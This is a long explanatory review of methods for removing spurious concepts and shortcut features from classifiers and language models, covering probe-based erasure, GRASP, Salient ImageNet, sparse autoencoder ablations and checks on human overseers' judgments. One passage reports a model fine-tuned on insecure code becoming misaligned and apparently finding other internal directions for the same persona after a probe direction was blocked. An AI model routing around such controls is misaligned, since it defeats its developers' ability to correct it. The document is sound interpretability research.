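An overseer might locate a concept by training a probe to detect it, rather than by reading features, and then remove the direction the probe uses. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows why this can damage the model's performance on its task. The result holds even under ideal conditions, where the model stores the concept separately from the task and the concept's own features are enough to detect it perfectly.

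With enough training, a probe trained as a standard linear classifier approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. If a task feature agrees with the concept in the cases nearest the boundary, giving that feature some weight widens the gap, so the probe uses it even if it could classify every case correctly without it.

For example, let m be an activation for profession and p one for gender. A clean gender probe would read only p. Suppose that the trained probe reads 0.6m + 0.8p instead. Projecting out its direction changes the profession activation to

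m′ = m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m − 0.48p

A classifier that used only m, and so did not depend on gender, now depends on it. For a person with m = 1 and p = 2, the new value is −0.32, and the classifier predicts the wrong profession.

Iterative null-space projection, a common method, repeats this step many times, training a new probe after each removal. Kumar and colleagues tested it on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. One classifier detected number words in sentences, and the concept to remove was sentence length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent, the level of random guessing. It fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated in the data.

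The same thing happened when they removed negation from a RoBERTa classifier that detected contradictions. Accuracy did not fall to the level of guessing when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for removal. This suggests that the correlation misled the probe, and that the drop was not simply due to losing negation, which is often needed to recognise a contradiction. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 percent.

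Stopping the removal early isn't safe. When sentence length and number words agreed 80 percent of the time, accuracy first dropped after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. Stopping at the first drop in accuracy would therefore have left a previously clean classifier dependent on sentence length.

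These results also undermine amnesic probing, a popular test of what a model uses. Researchers remove a concept in this way and, if accuracy drops, conclude that the model relied on it. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy also dropped in models that didn't rely on the removed concept.

Adversarial removal, in which the model trains against a probe that tries to detect the concept, did little better. It reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation, and it made no significant difference on the two sets of tweets. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the task alone would allow, like the 80 percent for nurses and professors. Reaching that level is weak evidence that the concept is gone, because a representation that still contains the concept can give the same probe accuracy as one that doesn't.

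SHIFT avoids part of this problem because its features come from an autoencoder trained on general text and a person decides what they mean. A gender probe trained on the ambiguous biographies could not distinguish gender from profession, because its training labels would be identical to a profession probe's.

### What newer erasure methods fix

More recent methods use the statistics of the activations to choose what to remove, without training one probe after another. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), describes a single projection that leaves every activation uncorrelated with the concept, so no linear classifier can detect the concept. The projection also preserves the activations' covariance with the task labels. Removing everything in one step avoids the gradual destruction that Kumar and colleagues observed.

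Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining an ordinary linear classifier after the projection, without penalising large weights, gives the same predictions for every projection that removes the same directions. The choice of projection matters only if the classifier stays frozen or the retraining includes such a penalty. A different projection therefore can't recover information that lay in the removed directions.

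It can't prevent mixing either. If m and p from the earlier example are each 1 or −1 and agree 80 percent of the time, their correlation is 0.6, and any linear score that is uncorrelated with p must be proportional to m − 0.6p. If m = 1 means "nurse" and p = 1 means "woman", a male nurse now gets a nurse score of 1.6 and a female nurse gets 0.4. Both scores have the right sign, but a classifier that had treated the two nurses alike now treats them differently, even though its scores are uncorrelated with gender overall.

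Linear erasure also leaves traces that a more flexible classifier can detect. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, address this with an autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept label separately. The encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and the decoder has to rebuild x from z and the label c. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (dependence between z and c)

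The decoder receives the concept separately, so z doesn't need to contain it. The second term penalises any remaining dependence on the concept, linear or not, and the first pushes z to keep everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that z retains all the other information in x if both terms reach their ideal values and the rest of the content is independent of the concept.

The codes were tested by training new classifiers on them, using the full set of biographies, which covers 28 professions. With activations from BERT, gender accuracy fell to about 56 percent, close to the 53.7 percent that comes from always answering "male". Profession accuracy was about 74 percent, compared with 56 to 61 percent for the best earlier method at a similar level of erasure. This is a large improvement on earlier methods, which either left gender in or greatly reduced profession accuracy, and the new method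 needs no profession labels.

The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is rarely true. Simai and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating three hidden quantities and making one increasingly related to the concept. The concept stayed undetectable throughout, and almost all the information about the two unrelated quantities remained. Information about the related quantity gradually declined, because keeping it would have made the concept detectable. The damage was limited to information that overlapped with the concept, whereas in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues it spread to the whole task.

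In the ambiguous set, though, gender and profession are perfectly correlated, so a code that is independent of gender must also be independent of profession. The method would need gender labels for biographies that break this pattern, and the overseer has no such labels.

Erasing a concept inside a language model while it writes is harder still. Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B with reconstructions meant to be non-toxic. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Most of the damage came from reconstruction error, and a larger code brought perplexity down to 10.9. New classifiers could still recover the original prompt's toxicity from the converted activations 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent before conversion. The prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity 71.4 percent of the time, so erasure can't go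 much further without also removing the topic.

### Blocking the correlation instead of the concept

GRASP, the fine-tuning method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, avoids the overlap problem because it blocks only new reliance on a concept. This removes the main risk of deleting features such as negation.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues ran the same procedure on insecure code with a probe direction taken from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. Misalignment was 0.6 percent after one pass through the training data but back up to 3.3 percent after two, and they suggest that the model had found other directions for the same persona. With the direction that GRASP takes from the weight change, which needs no labels, misalignment stayed at zero after two and three passes. At least in this experiment, the model was less able to work around the unlabelled direction.

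The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The unwanted factor must push the weights in the same direction on every example. The task must be varied enough to spread its own effect over many directions. The link between the factor and the task must be unlikely under the original model, so that learning it causes a large change. Telling nurses from professors is a single distinction, so the dominant direction could easily be the profession itself, or a mixture of profession and gender. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say they make no claim for the method where its assumptions fail.

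GRASP's results were more modest on real text. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on financial posts from Reddit, 70 percent of them right-leaning, and measured how often it gave right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics. The rate was 33.6 percent before fine-tuning, 47.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.7 percent with GRASP, so nearly half the increase remained. With GRASP, the substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5, better than the 0.77 from ordinary fine-tuning but well below the original model's 1.69.

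GRASP doesn't solve the problem in Khani and Liang's smallest example either. If the weight on s starts at zero and stays fixed during training, the model ends up with weights of 2 and 0, just as if s had been deleted. Whether that is an improvement still depends on α, which can't be determined from the training case. GRASP and the new erasure methods also don't protect against a second shortcut that nobody has identified. Blocking the first shortcut can cause the second to gain weight in training, or can remove the feature that had been outweighing it.

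## What overseers see and how well they judge relevance

An overseer has to recognise a shortcut before removing it. In SHIFT, the overseer reads a few passages for each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. The largest collection of such judgments comes from image classification, where crowd workers have assessed 5,000 feature-class pairs.

### Five images and a question about location

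Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, wanted to find the spurious features of ImageNet classifiers without having to guess them in advance. They examined the 2,048 units just before the output of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They chose a version trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes they ranked the units by

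importance = average activation × weight on the class

and kept the top five, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and feature. The average covers the training images that the network assigned to the class.

Five workers judged each pair of class and feature. They saw the five images in the class that most activated the feature, with a heatmap showing in red where the feature was active, and copies of the images altered to strengthen the feature. They also saw the class's name and definition. They said whether the red area was on part of the main object, on some other object or on the background. If most workers chose another object or the background, Singla and Feizi called the feature spurious. This happened for 160 pairs, or 14 percent.

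*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the study to the other 768 classes, where workers judged 468 of 3,840 pairs spurious. All five features were spurious in 15 of the 1,000 classes, including space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt.

Location seems to have decided most answers. In their written reasons, workers used the word "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times. They used "amplified", which referred to the altered images, only 29 times. (The instructions did tell them to ignore the altered images unless the red area covered several objects.)

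But Singla and Feizi also give a formal definition, in which the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. The workers' answers about location don't establish this claim about how images and labels relate.

An earlier version of the question came closer, defining a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. Singla and Feizi treated this as a problem and changed the wording, but the workers had answered correctly. Any one part of a dog can be hidden, so each part counts as spurious on its own, although hiding all of them would leave nothing to recognise. The new wording avoids this problem only because the new question is a different one. An overseer who considers whether the model could manage without each feature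 separately can make the same mistake and dismiss features that matter together.

### Where location and need come apart

One photograph discussed by Singla and colleagues shows a flame, but most of the matchstick is outside the frame. The flame counts as spurious because it isn't part of the matchstick, but it allowed the classifier to give the right answer. In another photograph, the classifier mistook a fireboat for an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. The flame and the sky both count as spurious under the question the workers answered, even though removing the flame feature would cause an error and removing the sky feature might prevent one.

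To see which case is more common, Singla and colleagues compared the images that the network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly, which they could do for 324 classes. In 84 of them, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, so the spurious features were causing errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious features were helping to correct errors that the core features would have caused. The other classes showed neither pattern. The workers' verdicts were therefore a good guide in about five out of six of the classes that showed a pattern. Singla and colleagues still warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences.

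Whether a feature is judged core or spurious also depends on the class. One feature that seems to respond to mountains is core for volcanoes and valleys but spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives similar examples, such as a flower feature that is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. If an overseer set the mountain feature to zero to stop the network from recognising ibexes by their scenery, the network would also lose evidence for volcanoes. An overseer could avoid this by cutting only the connection from the feature to the ibex class, but SHIFT sets the feature itself to zero.

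Wang and colleagues also found classes on which models did worse when the spurious cue was present, because the cue was more strongly associated with another class. Many of the images involved had the wrong label or showed several objects. In such cases, correcting the labels may be better than editing the model.

### Where the verdicts held up

The workers did identify cues that matter to models' accuracy. Wang and colleagues ranked the images in each class by how strongly they activated the features that workers had called spurious. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on images where these features were weak. Retraining only the final layer on such images closed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

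Singla and colleagues used the workers' verdicts to train new networks. They added noise to everything outside the core regions in some batches of training images, and penalised the network for being sensitive to those outer areas. Accuracy on images with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0 to 63.9 percent. Some of this gain is to be expected, because the training and the test both rely on the workers' verdicts about what is core. The result on clean images is more informative. Accuracy there went from 74.4 to 75.0 percent, so discouraging the network from using what the workers had rejected didn't make it worse at classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs. These photographs resemble the training images, however, so the result doesn't show how the network would perform on other kinds of images.

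These successes fit SHIFT's result on Pythia, where people chose better than a ranking based on the correct labels, and CAFT's, where reading the features worked better than automated labelling. In most of these cases, the unwanted cue was easy to recognise and the model represented it separately from the task.

### How the choice of evidence can mislead

Overseers see only some of a model's features. SHIFT shows them the features whose effect passes a threshold, and the ImageNet workers saw only the top five for each class. Under the importance formula, a feature that counts against a class gets a negative score, so it is unlikely to be shown. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, so a longer list might have changed the results.

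A threshold can also change how well a feature's apparent relevance predicts whether it is needed. Suppose an autoencoder has 100 features that look relevant to telling nurses from professors and 100 that look irrelevant. The table gives two invented cases. In both cases, 90 percent of the needed features in each group pass the threshold.

| Case | Appearance | Needed, among all features | Needed, among listed features |
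|---|---|---|---|
| The list hides a pattern | Relevant | 40 of 100 | 36 of 72 |
| The list hides a pattern | Irrelevant | 10 of 100 | 9 of 18 |
| The list creates a pattern | Relevant | 20 of 100 | 18 of 26 |
| The list creates a pattern | Irrelevant | 20 of 100 | 18 of 58 |

In the first case, an overseer with wide experience of the autoencoder would correctly believe that features that look irrelevant are seldom needed. But most of the unneeded features in this group do nothing on biographies, so only 10 percent of them pass the threshold. Among unneeded features that look relevant, 60 percent pass, because they help on the training data even though other features could replace them. On the list, half of the features in each group are needed, so how relevant a feature looks no longer helps the overseer judge whether it is needed.

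In the second case, whether a feature looks relevant is unrelated to whether it is needed, across all the features. Half of the unneeded features that look irrelevant are shortcuts and pass the threshold. Only 10 percent of the unneeded features that look relevant pass, because they duplicate one another and each has a small effect. On the list, 69 percent of the features that look relevant are needed, compared with 31 percent of the others. An overseer who judged need by appearance would do fairly well on this list, but would be wrong to apply the same rule to the rest of the model.

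This is collider bias again, with inclusion on the list as the common effect. This explanation is an inference, since no study seems to have measured how appearance relates to need on or off such a list. The first case seems closer to SHIFT, because removing random features from the biography classifier changed almost nothing.

Overseers also see only the passages where a feature activates most strongly. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 50 passages containing "she" and an activation of 1 on 950 passages where the model identifies whose job a sentence describes. An overseer shown the top 20 passages would see only ones containing "she". But ablation removes the feature everywhere, and about 86 percent of its total activation is in passages the overseer never saw.

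Singla and colleagues checked whether a feature's top five images were representative by asking workers whether the heatmaps still highlighted the same thing across the top 20 percent of a class's images. Most workers said yes for 96.5 percent of the core features and 86.8 percent of the spurious ones. So the top five images were usually a fair guide to the top 20 percent, but less often for the spurious features, which someone might want to delete. The check doesn't cover weaker activations or the feature's role in other classes.

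Looking at the images that activate a feature least can help overseers understand what it detects. Singla and Feizi warned that heatmaps might miss signals that have no particular location, such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues later studied a classifier of hair colour in photographs of celebrities and found features that focused on faces. The images that most activated these features appeared to show people of one race, and the images that least activated them appeared to show people of another. The contrast suggested that the classifier associated brown skin with brown hair, which a heatmap over a face could not have shown.

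### Does the label predict what an edit does?

An overseer who deletes a feature needs its label to be right about more than the examples they saw. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the popular label "reasoning feature" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Researchers often find these features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or short phrases that activated each feature most strongly.

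Inserting words noticeably activated 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. However, a rise of only 0.2 standard deviations counted as noticeable, and each feature was classified by its strongest response to several ways of inserting words. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 percent of the features showed a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Many of the features therefore seem to respond to typical phrasing rather than to reasoning itself.

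The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each of 248 remaining features detected, then wrote counterexamples: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. It judged none of them to be genuine reasoning features. The test was strict, with up to ten rounds of attempts, and a feature that responds partly to reasoning would probably fail it. Ma and colleagues also allow that reasoning may be spread over many features.

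A feature can be important even if its label is wrong. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified three of the top features, one at a time, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. They call the changes minimal or harmful, but a loss of 24 points is large. The result shows that an overseer can't assume a feature that responds to stock phrases has no influence on the answers. It doesn't show what deleting the feature would do, because amplifying a feature this much could disrupt a model for many reasons.

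In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating a feature, using four models and eleven tasks. One method correlated the feature's activation with the probability of the correct answer across prompts. The other used the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to the activation inside the model. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the correlation method in 17 to 35 percent. The correlation method did worse than guessing partly because it used only activations at the last position in the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for features active elsewhere, and these predictions counted as errors.

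Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9 percent of the time. Deleting the feature that a correlation-based ranking placed first hardly changed this. Deleting the one it placed 23rd raised the figure to 40.3 percent, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, but they also prove that ordinary prompts show a model's behavior only for combinations of activations that occur naturally, and that deleting a feature can produce a combination that never does.

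SHIFT already ranks features by gradients, so this result supports how it makes its list. The overseer's reading of passages is closer to the correlation method, since passages show when a feature is active, not what it does. But the gradient can't replace the overseer, because it doesn't show whether a change in the output would be an improvement on new data.

Labels did better in the simplest case, features that respond to one word and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features in all 208 layers of seven combinations of model and autoencoder. Deletion significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 layers. The size of the effect was much less consistent. The average fall was 0.52 for numbers but only 0.06 for common nouns, and the effect also depended on the autoencoder. With one family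 of autoencoders, the word nearly regained its place in the model's ranking of next words 96 to 98 percent of the time.

This is reassuring for the biography classifier, where many of the deleted features responded to words like "she". But the result concerns whether the model will produce such words, not whether it also uses the features to keep track of who is who.

The effects of removing more abstract features are harder to predict. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in its output. Few features had one consistent effect. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects. Features involved in copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt mostly did not, presumably because the right output changes with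 the prompt. An overseer could describe such a feature correctly and still not know how removing it would change a particular answer.

Deleting a feature may also do nothing even though the model uses the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small network that stores 22 known features in eight dimensions, trained autoencoders on it and matched each known feature to the closest learned direction. In a poor autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matched directions were never active when the feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a good one, this was true of 2 of 22. A rerun with stricter controls on randomness gave 3 of 18 and 2 of 22, so the rate for poor autoencoders is very uncertain. (The abstract describes the 17 as features that passed the usual standard for a match, but according to the body only one of them did.)

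The two failures in the good autoencoder had almost perfect matches. The network had stored features in pairs, as opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder had learned only one direction for each pair. Its coefficients can't be negative, so each learned direction was active for only one feature of its pair. An overseer who named a direction after the other feature would see no change when ablating that direction, and might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the feature. In a small check on GPT-2, Bal found this kind of inactivity in one of seven matched features.

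A label given to a feature in one autoencoder may not apply to the matching feature in another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compared the effects of ablating matching features in autoencoders for image models, using 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. The pass rates were 12, 41 and 70 percent. No pair passed when the researcher shuffled the matches, so the agreement was not due to chance. Replacing the matching feature with up to eight features barely improved the agreement.

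The study also aimed to test whether matching features keep the same name, but the available image annotations provided names for too few of them. Even so, an overseer shouldn't reuse a list of deletions with a retrained autoencoder without retesting the list.

### How people reason about common effects

Even with accurate labels, an overseer has to reason about causes, and people are known to reason poorly about common effects, which are effects shared by two or more causes. The Monty Hall problem is the classic example. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, must open a different door with no prize behind it. The host opens door 3 and offers the contestant a switch to door 2. Most people stay with door 1 because they think the prize is equally likely to be behind either remaining door.

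Switching wins two times in three. If the prize is behind door 1, the host can open either door 2 or door 3, and opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. Seeing door 3 open therefore makes door 2 twice as likely as door 1.

Burns and Wieth (2004) argue in *The Collider Principle in Causal Reasoning* that the Monty Hall problem is hard because people miss its causal structure. The contestant's choice and the prize's location are independent, but together they determine which door the host opens. Once people know which door the host opened, the contestant's choice is informative about the prize's location. In four experiments, people did better when the story involved a competition, which makes it clearer that the outcome depends on both causes. Those who understood the causal structure were also more likely to solve the problem.

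In *Do People Reason Rationally About Causally Related Events?*, Rottman and Hastie (2016) had people learn how three events were related and then make predictions. Participants' judgments generally moved in the right direction, but often too little. They also often failed to lower their estimate of how likely one cause was after learning that another had occurred.

An overseer faces a similar problem with the ambiguous biographies. Gender and profession go together there because of how someone selected the biographies, just as the host's rule links the contestant's choice to the prize. An overseer who forgets about the selection may treat the link as a fact about nurses, or may assume that a feature that tracks both must represent gender.

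Training can help. Burns and Wieth taught people the collider principle, and the training carried over to the standard Monty Hall problem. As far as the published work shows, no one has tested whether such training also helps people judge a model's features, or whether it helps to give overseers an explicit causal diagram. A diagram could prevent mistakes in reasoning, such as treating a selected sample as typical, but someone would still have to examine the model to discover that a feature labelled "hospitals" also carries most of the evidence about nursing tasks.

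### Agreement between overseers

Asking several people reduces careless errors. If each of five workers is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. But voting doesn't help when everyone misunderstands the question in the same way, as the dog's limbs showed. A majority verdict also treats a vote of three to two like a unanimous one. (Singla and Feizi report 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each, which comes to 1,160 answers and not the 5,800 that five answers per pair would require, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

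Language models can replace the workers, and Wang and colleagues suggest automating the interpretation where cost matters. But in tests of SHIFT, the language model that Karvonen and colleagues used as a judge agreed only moderately with human labels. If the model and the humans had each labelled half the features as related to the concept, its kappa scores would mean that they disagreed on 28 percent of the features for gender and 21 percent for profession. The model also tended to miss real connections. This bias is worse than random error because asking the same model again won't cancel it.

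In *UNMASK*, GPT-4o listed "stupid" and "excellent" as inessential to judging film reviews, a mistake a crowd worker probably would not have made.

No study seems to have directly compared experts with crowd workers on the same features. Expertise should help overseers spot wrong labels. Someone who knows cardiology would see that a feature active on heart valve replacements isn't about vehicle repairs, even if that is its public label. But expertise can also make an overseer too confident that a variable is irrelevant, as a doctor might be about age in the blood pressure example.

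Some disagreements between overseers reflect different goals rather than errors. Wang and colleagues value human involvement because it lets people decide which cues a model's accuracy shouldn't depend on. One overseer may want a model to recognise butterflies without flowers, while another, sorting holiday photographs, may be happy for it to use them. But if they disagree about whether deleting the flower feature would make the model worse at recognising daisies, at least one of them is wrong, and a vote can't determine which.

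## Checks on an overseer's selection

An experiment on a classifier can often settle whether deleting a flower feature would harm it, which a vote among overseers can't do. Other mistakes are easier to catch by examining the argument for the deletion before anyone edits the model. That argument needs five premises: (1) the feature's label is right, (2) the labelled thing is outside the task, (3) what is outside the task isn't needed, (4) the deletion removes nothing else, and (5) the edited model relies on what the developer intended. The table lists the checks in the order an overseer would use them.

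| Check | Premises | Data needed | Main cost | Tried so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the data graph and the setting of use | 2, 3 | None | Overseer's time | In statistics, not for deleting features |
| Sort features by role, with a second overseer | 1, 2, 3 | Passages for each feature | Twice the reading | Only as "relevant" or "irrelevant" |
| Compare several diagrams | 3 | None | Small once the diagrams exist | On regressions only |
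| Edit the input | 3, 5 | Texts that someone can rewrite | About $10 for one automated run | On text classifiers |
| Ablate singly, jointly and at random | 1, 4 | Training data | Computing time | Yes, in part |
| Measure accuracy by group | 4, 5 | A balanced sample | Finding rare cases | Yes |

Nobody seems to have run the whole sequence on one model.

### The diagram and the setting

The overseer starts by writing down what causes what in the data, the rule used to select the training examples, and where the model will be used. For the biographies, the selection rule is the most important entry because it ties gender perfectly to profession. The setting matters because a suppressor that helps at one hospital can do harm at another. Writing this down lets others criticise the beliefs behind a deletion, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are true.

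People aren't very good at drawing diagrams of their causal beliefs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes research in which people's answers to a list of questions predicted their choices well, but the diagrams they drew predicted neither their choices nor their answers. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal inference, notes that even domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation, and suggests guiding them through what-if scenarios. An overseer can probably answer a question like "Would a longer biography mention hospitals more often?" more reliably than they can draw a causal diagram.

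Someone else can then draw the diagram from the answers and work out what it implies about the data. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015) describes a program that works out these implications automatically. For example, if nothing in the diagram connects a biography's length to gender or profession, length should be uncorrelated with the label, which can be tested with the ambiguous set alone. A diagram that passes may still be wrong, since different diagrams can imply the same correlations.

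### Sorting features by role

The overseer uses the diagram to assign each feature one of the roles from the earlier sections. Each role suggests a default decision.

| Role | How to recognise it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Changing it never changes the right answer, and it corrects no other feature | Delete it if the model uses it |
| Suppressor | Unrelated to the answer, but related to the noise in an informative feature | Keep it if that relationship will hold in use |
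| Mediator | Evidence reaches the answer through it | Keep it |
| Context-dependent | Changing it can change the right answer, depending on the rest of the input | Keep it |
| Proxy | Correlated with something else that matters | Decide by what it stands in for |

A proxy for gender in the biographies should go, whereas race in the cancer model partly stands in for causes that nobody recorded.

Overseers also need the option of answering "unknown". *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* named a feature only if a single category of object accounted for at least half of its activation, both on the images used to choose the name and on new ones. More than nine in ten features got no name. Many of those may have a meaning that the limited list of categories didn't cover. Still, an overseer who has to assign every feature one of five roles will be guessing about some of them.

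A second overseer should repeat the sorting without seeing the first one's verdicts. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure*, two research assistants turned the same written statements into diagrams. If one drew a link between two factors, the other did so 77 percent of the time, but their diagrams were identical in only 51 percent of cases. The lower figure is more relevant here because a feature's role depends on a pattern of arrows. Two overseers can agree that length and hospital words are connected and still disagree about whether length is a suppressor. Where possible, an experiment should settle such a disagreement. Sorting twice can't catch a mistake that both overseers make.

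### Several diagrams instead of one

When overseers disagree, each may have a defensible diagram. Okubo proposes keeping such diagrams side by side when choosing controls for a regression. Adapted to deletions, the procedure has four steps:

1. Agree on the task, the setting and the undisputed arrows.
2. Draw one diagram for each defensible view of the disputed features.
3. For each diagram, list the deletions that would be safe if it were true.
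4. Delete only what is safe under all of them.

Okubo requires a reason for every disputed arrow, either a documented mechanism or an explicit case for considering a hypothetical one. Without this requirement, the fourth step would block every deletion, because someone can always imagine a diagram in which a feature matters. Okubo also recommends asking the colleague most likely to dispute a finding to draw the diagram under which it fails. For a model edit, that might be the person accountable for the model's mistakes.

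The third step has to consider deletions together. Okubo gives an example with two controls and two causal diagrams. Under either diagram, an analyst can drop one control, whichever it is, if the other stays. Under one diagram the analyst can also drop both, but under the other at least one has to stay, because each blocks the same back-door path. Features that duplicate each other create the same problem for an overseer, since each looks dispensable as long as the other remains.

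In one of Okubo's simulations the true effect was 0.5, and four candidate diagrams led to average estimates of 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09. Each diagram's estimates varied little, so an analyst who considered only one diagram would have had no indication of whether it was wrong. When Okubo left out the true diagram, the other three still gave precise, statistically significant and incorrect estimates. Adding a hidden common cause that none of the diagrams included also biased the estimates without any sign of a problem. Comparing diagrams therefore shows where they disagree but doesn't reveal an error they all share.

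Automatic selection didn't solve the problem either. When Okubo used a standard statistical method to choose controls by their predictive power, the method kept the mediator in every run, and the estimate was 0.42 too low.

The fourth step is stricter than anything in Okubo's paper, which reports the result under each diagram and leaves the reader to compare them. An overseer has to choose, because a feature is either in the model or out of it. Keeping every disputed feature means keeping some shortcuts. If a remaining shortcut would do more harm than a missing feature, the developer could reasonably delete the disputed features instead.

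### Editing the input

The overseer can now test the claim directly by changing the property in some inputs and checking whether the right answer changes and whether the model's answer does.

| Right answer | Model's answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Changes | A shortcut, so deletion may help |
| Same | Same | No shortcut found, so there is no reason to delete |
| Changes | Changes | A needed feature |
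| Changes | Same | The model ignores something it should use, and deletion won't fix that |

A feature in the first row may still be unsafe to remove. Changing the entry for race on a medical form changes the model's prediction but not the patient's cancer risk, yet deleting race made the cancer model worse. A property in the second row may also be unsafe to remove, even though it has no visible influence. When a suppressor changes in the world, the feature it corrects changes too, and the two effects cancel out.

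*UNMASK* automates this kind of test for text classifiers:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of unlabelled training examples and proposes recurring patterns that aren't essential to the task. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. For natural language inference, this reduced 625 patterns to 172.
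3. The program tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The association must be statistically significant, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and must hold again on 30 percent of the examples that the program had set aside. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
4. The program finds examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. The pattern goes forward only if the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these examples than when the pattern is absent.
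5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the old label. The rewrite counts only if the two labels match.
6. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the rewriting lowers the classifier's probability for the usual label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

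The third step also has to account for chance associations. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the usual 5 percent level even if no pattern had any real association. *UNMASK* corrects for this, and a pattern needed a p-value below about 0.004 to pass.

Of the ten patterns for inference, the procedure confirmed nine as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs. Both classifiers learned from the same data, so reasoning about the data graph could not have revealed this difference.

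The pattern with the strongest association, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test for both classifiers. A classifier may ignore a strong correlation, but this result doesn't show that, although *UNMASK* takes it as evidence. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that the procedure confirmed for BERT. With only 27 usable rewrites, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. An overseer should treat a result like this as inconclusive.

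On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the procedure confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Most concerned identity terms, such as names of religions, but insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points, which is an upper limit because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, and few people would want a filter to ignore them. They met the criteria because a toxic comment can remain toxic for other reasons without the insult. The ImageNet workers who called a dog's limbs spurious reasoned the same way.

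*UNMASK* therefore gives good evidence about whether a classifier relies on a pattern, but much weaker evidence about whether it should. A person who audited 100 accepted rewrites found that 94 had kept the right label. A full run on the inference data cost $9.54 in language model fees. The procedure can find only patterns that a line of code can describe, which excludes style. Its fourth step also needs examples in which pattern and label disagree, and the ambiguous biographies contain almost none for "she".

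Retraining a model on balanced data can work better than deleting a shortcut from it. For the comments, *UNMASK* used the patterns to build balanced groups from the training data and retrained BERT's final layer on them. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, slightly above the 70.1 percent that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand. Erasing the patterns' directions from the model raised that accuracy only to 65.4 percent.

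### Ablating features one by one and together

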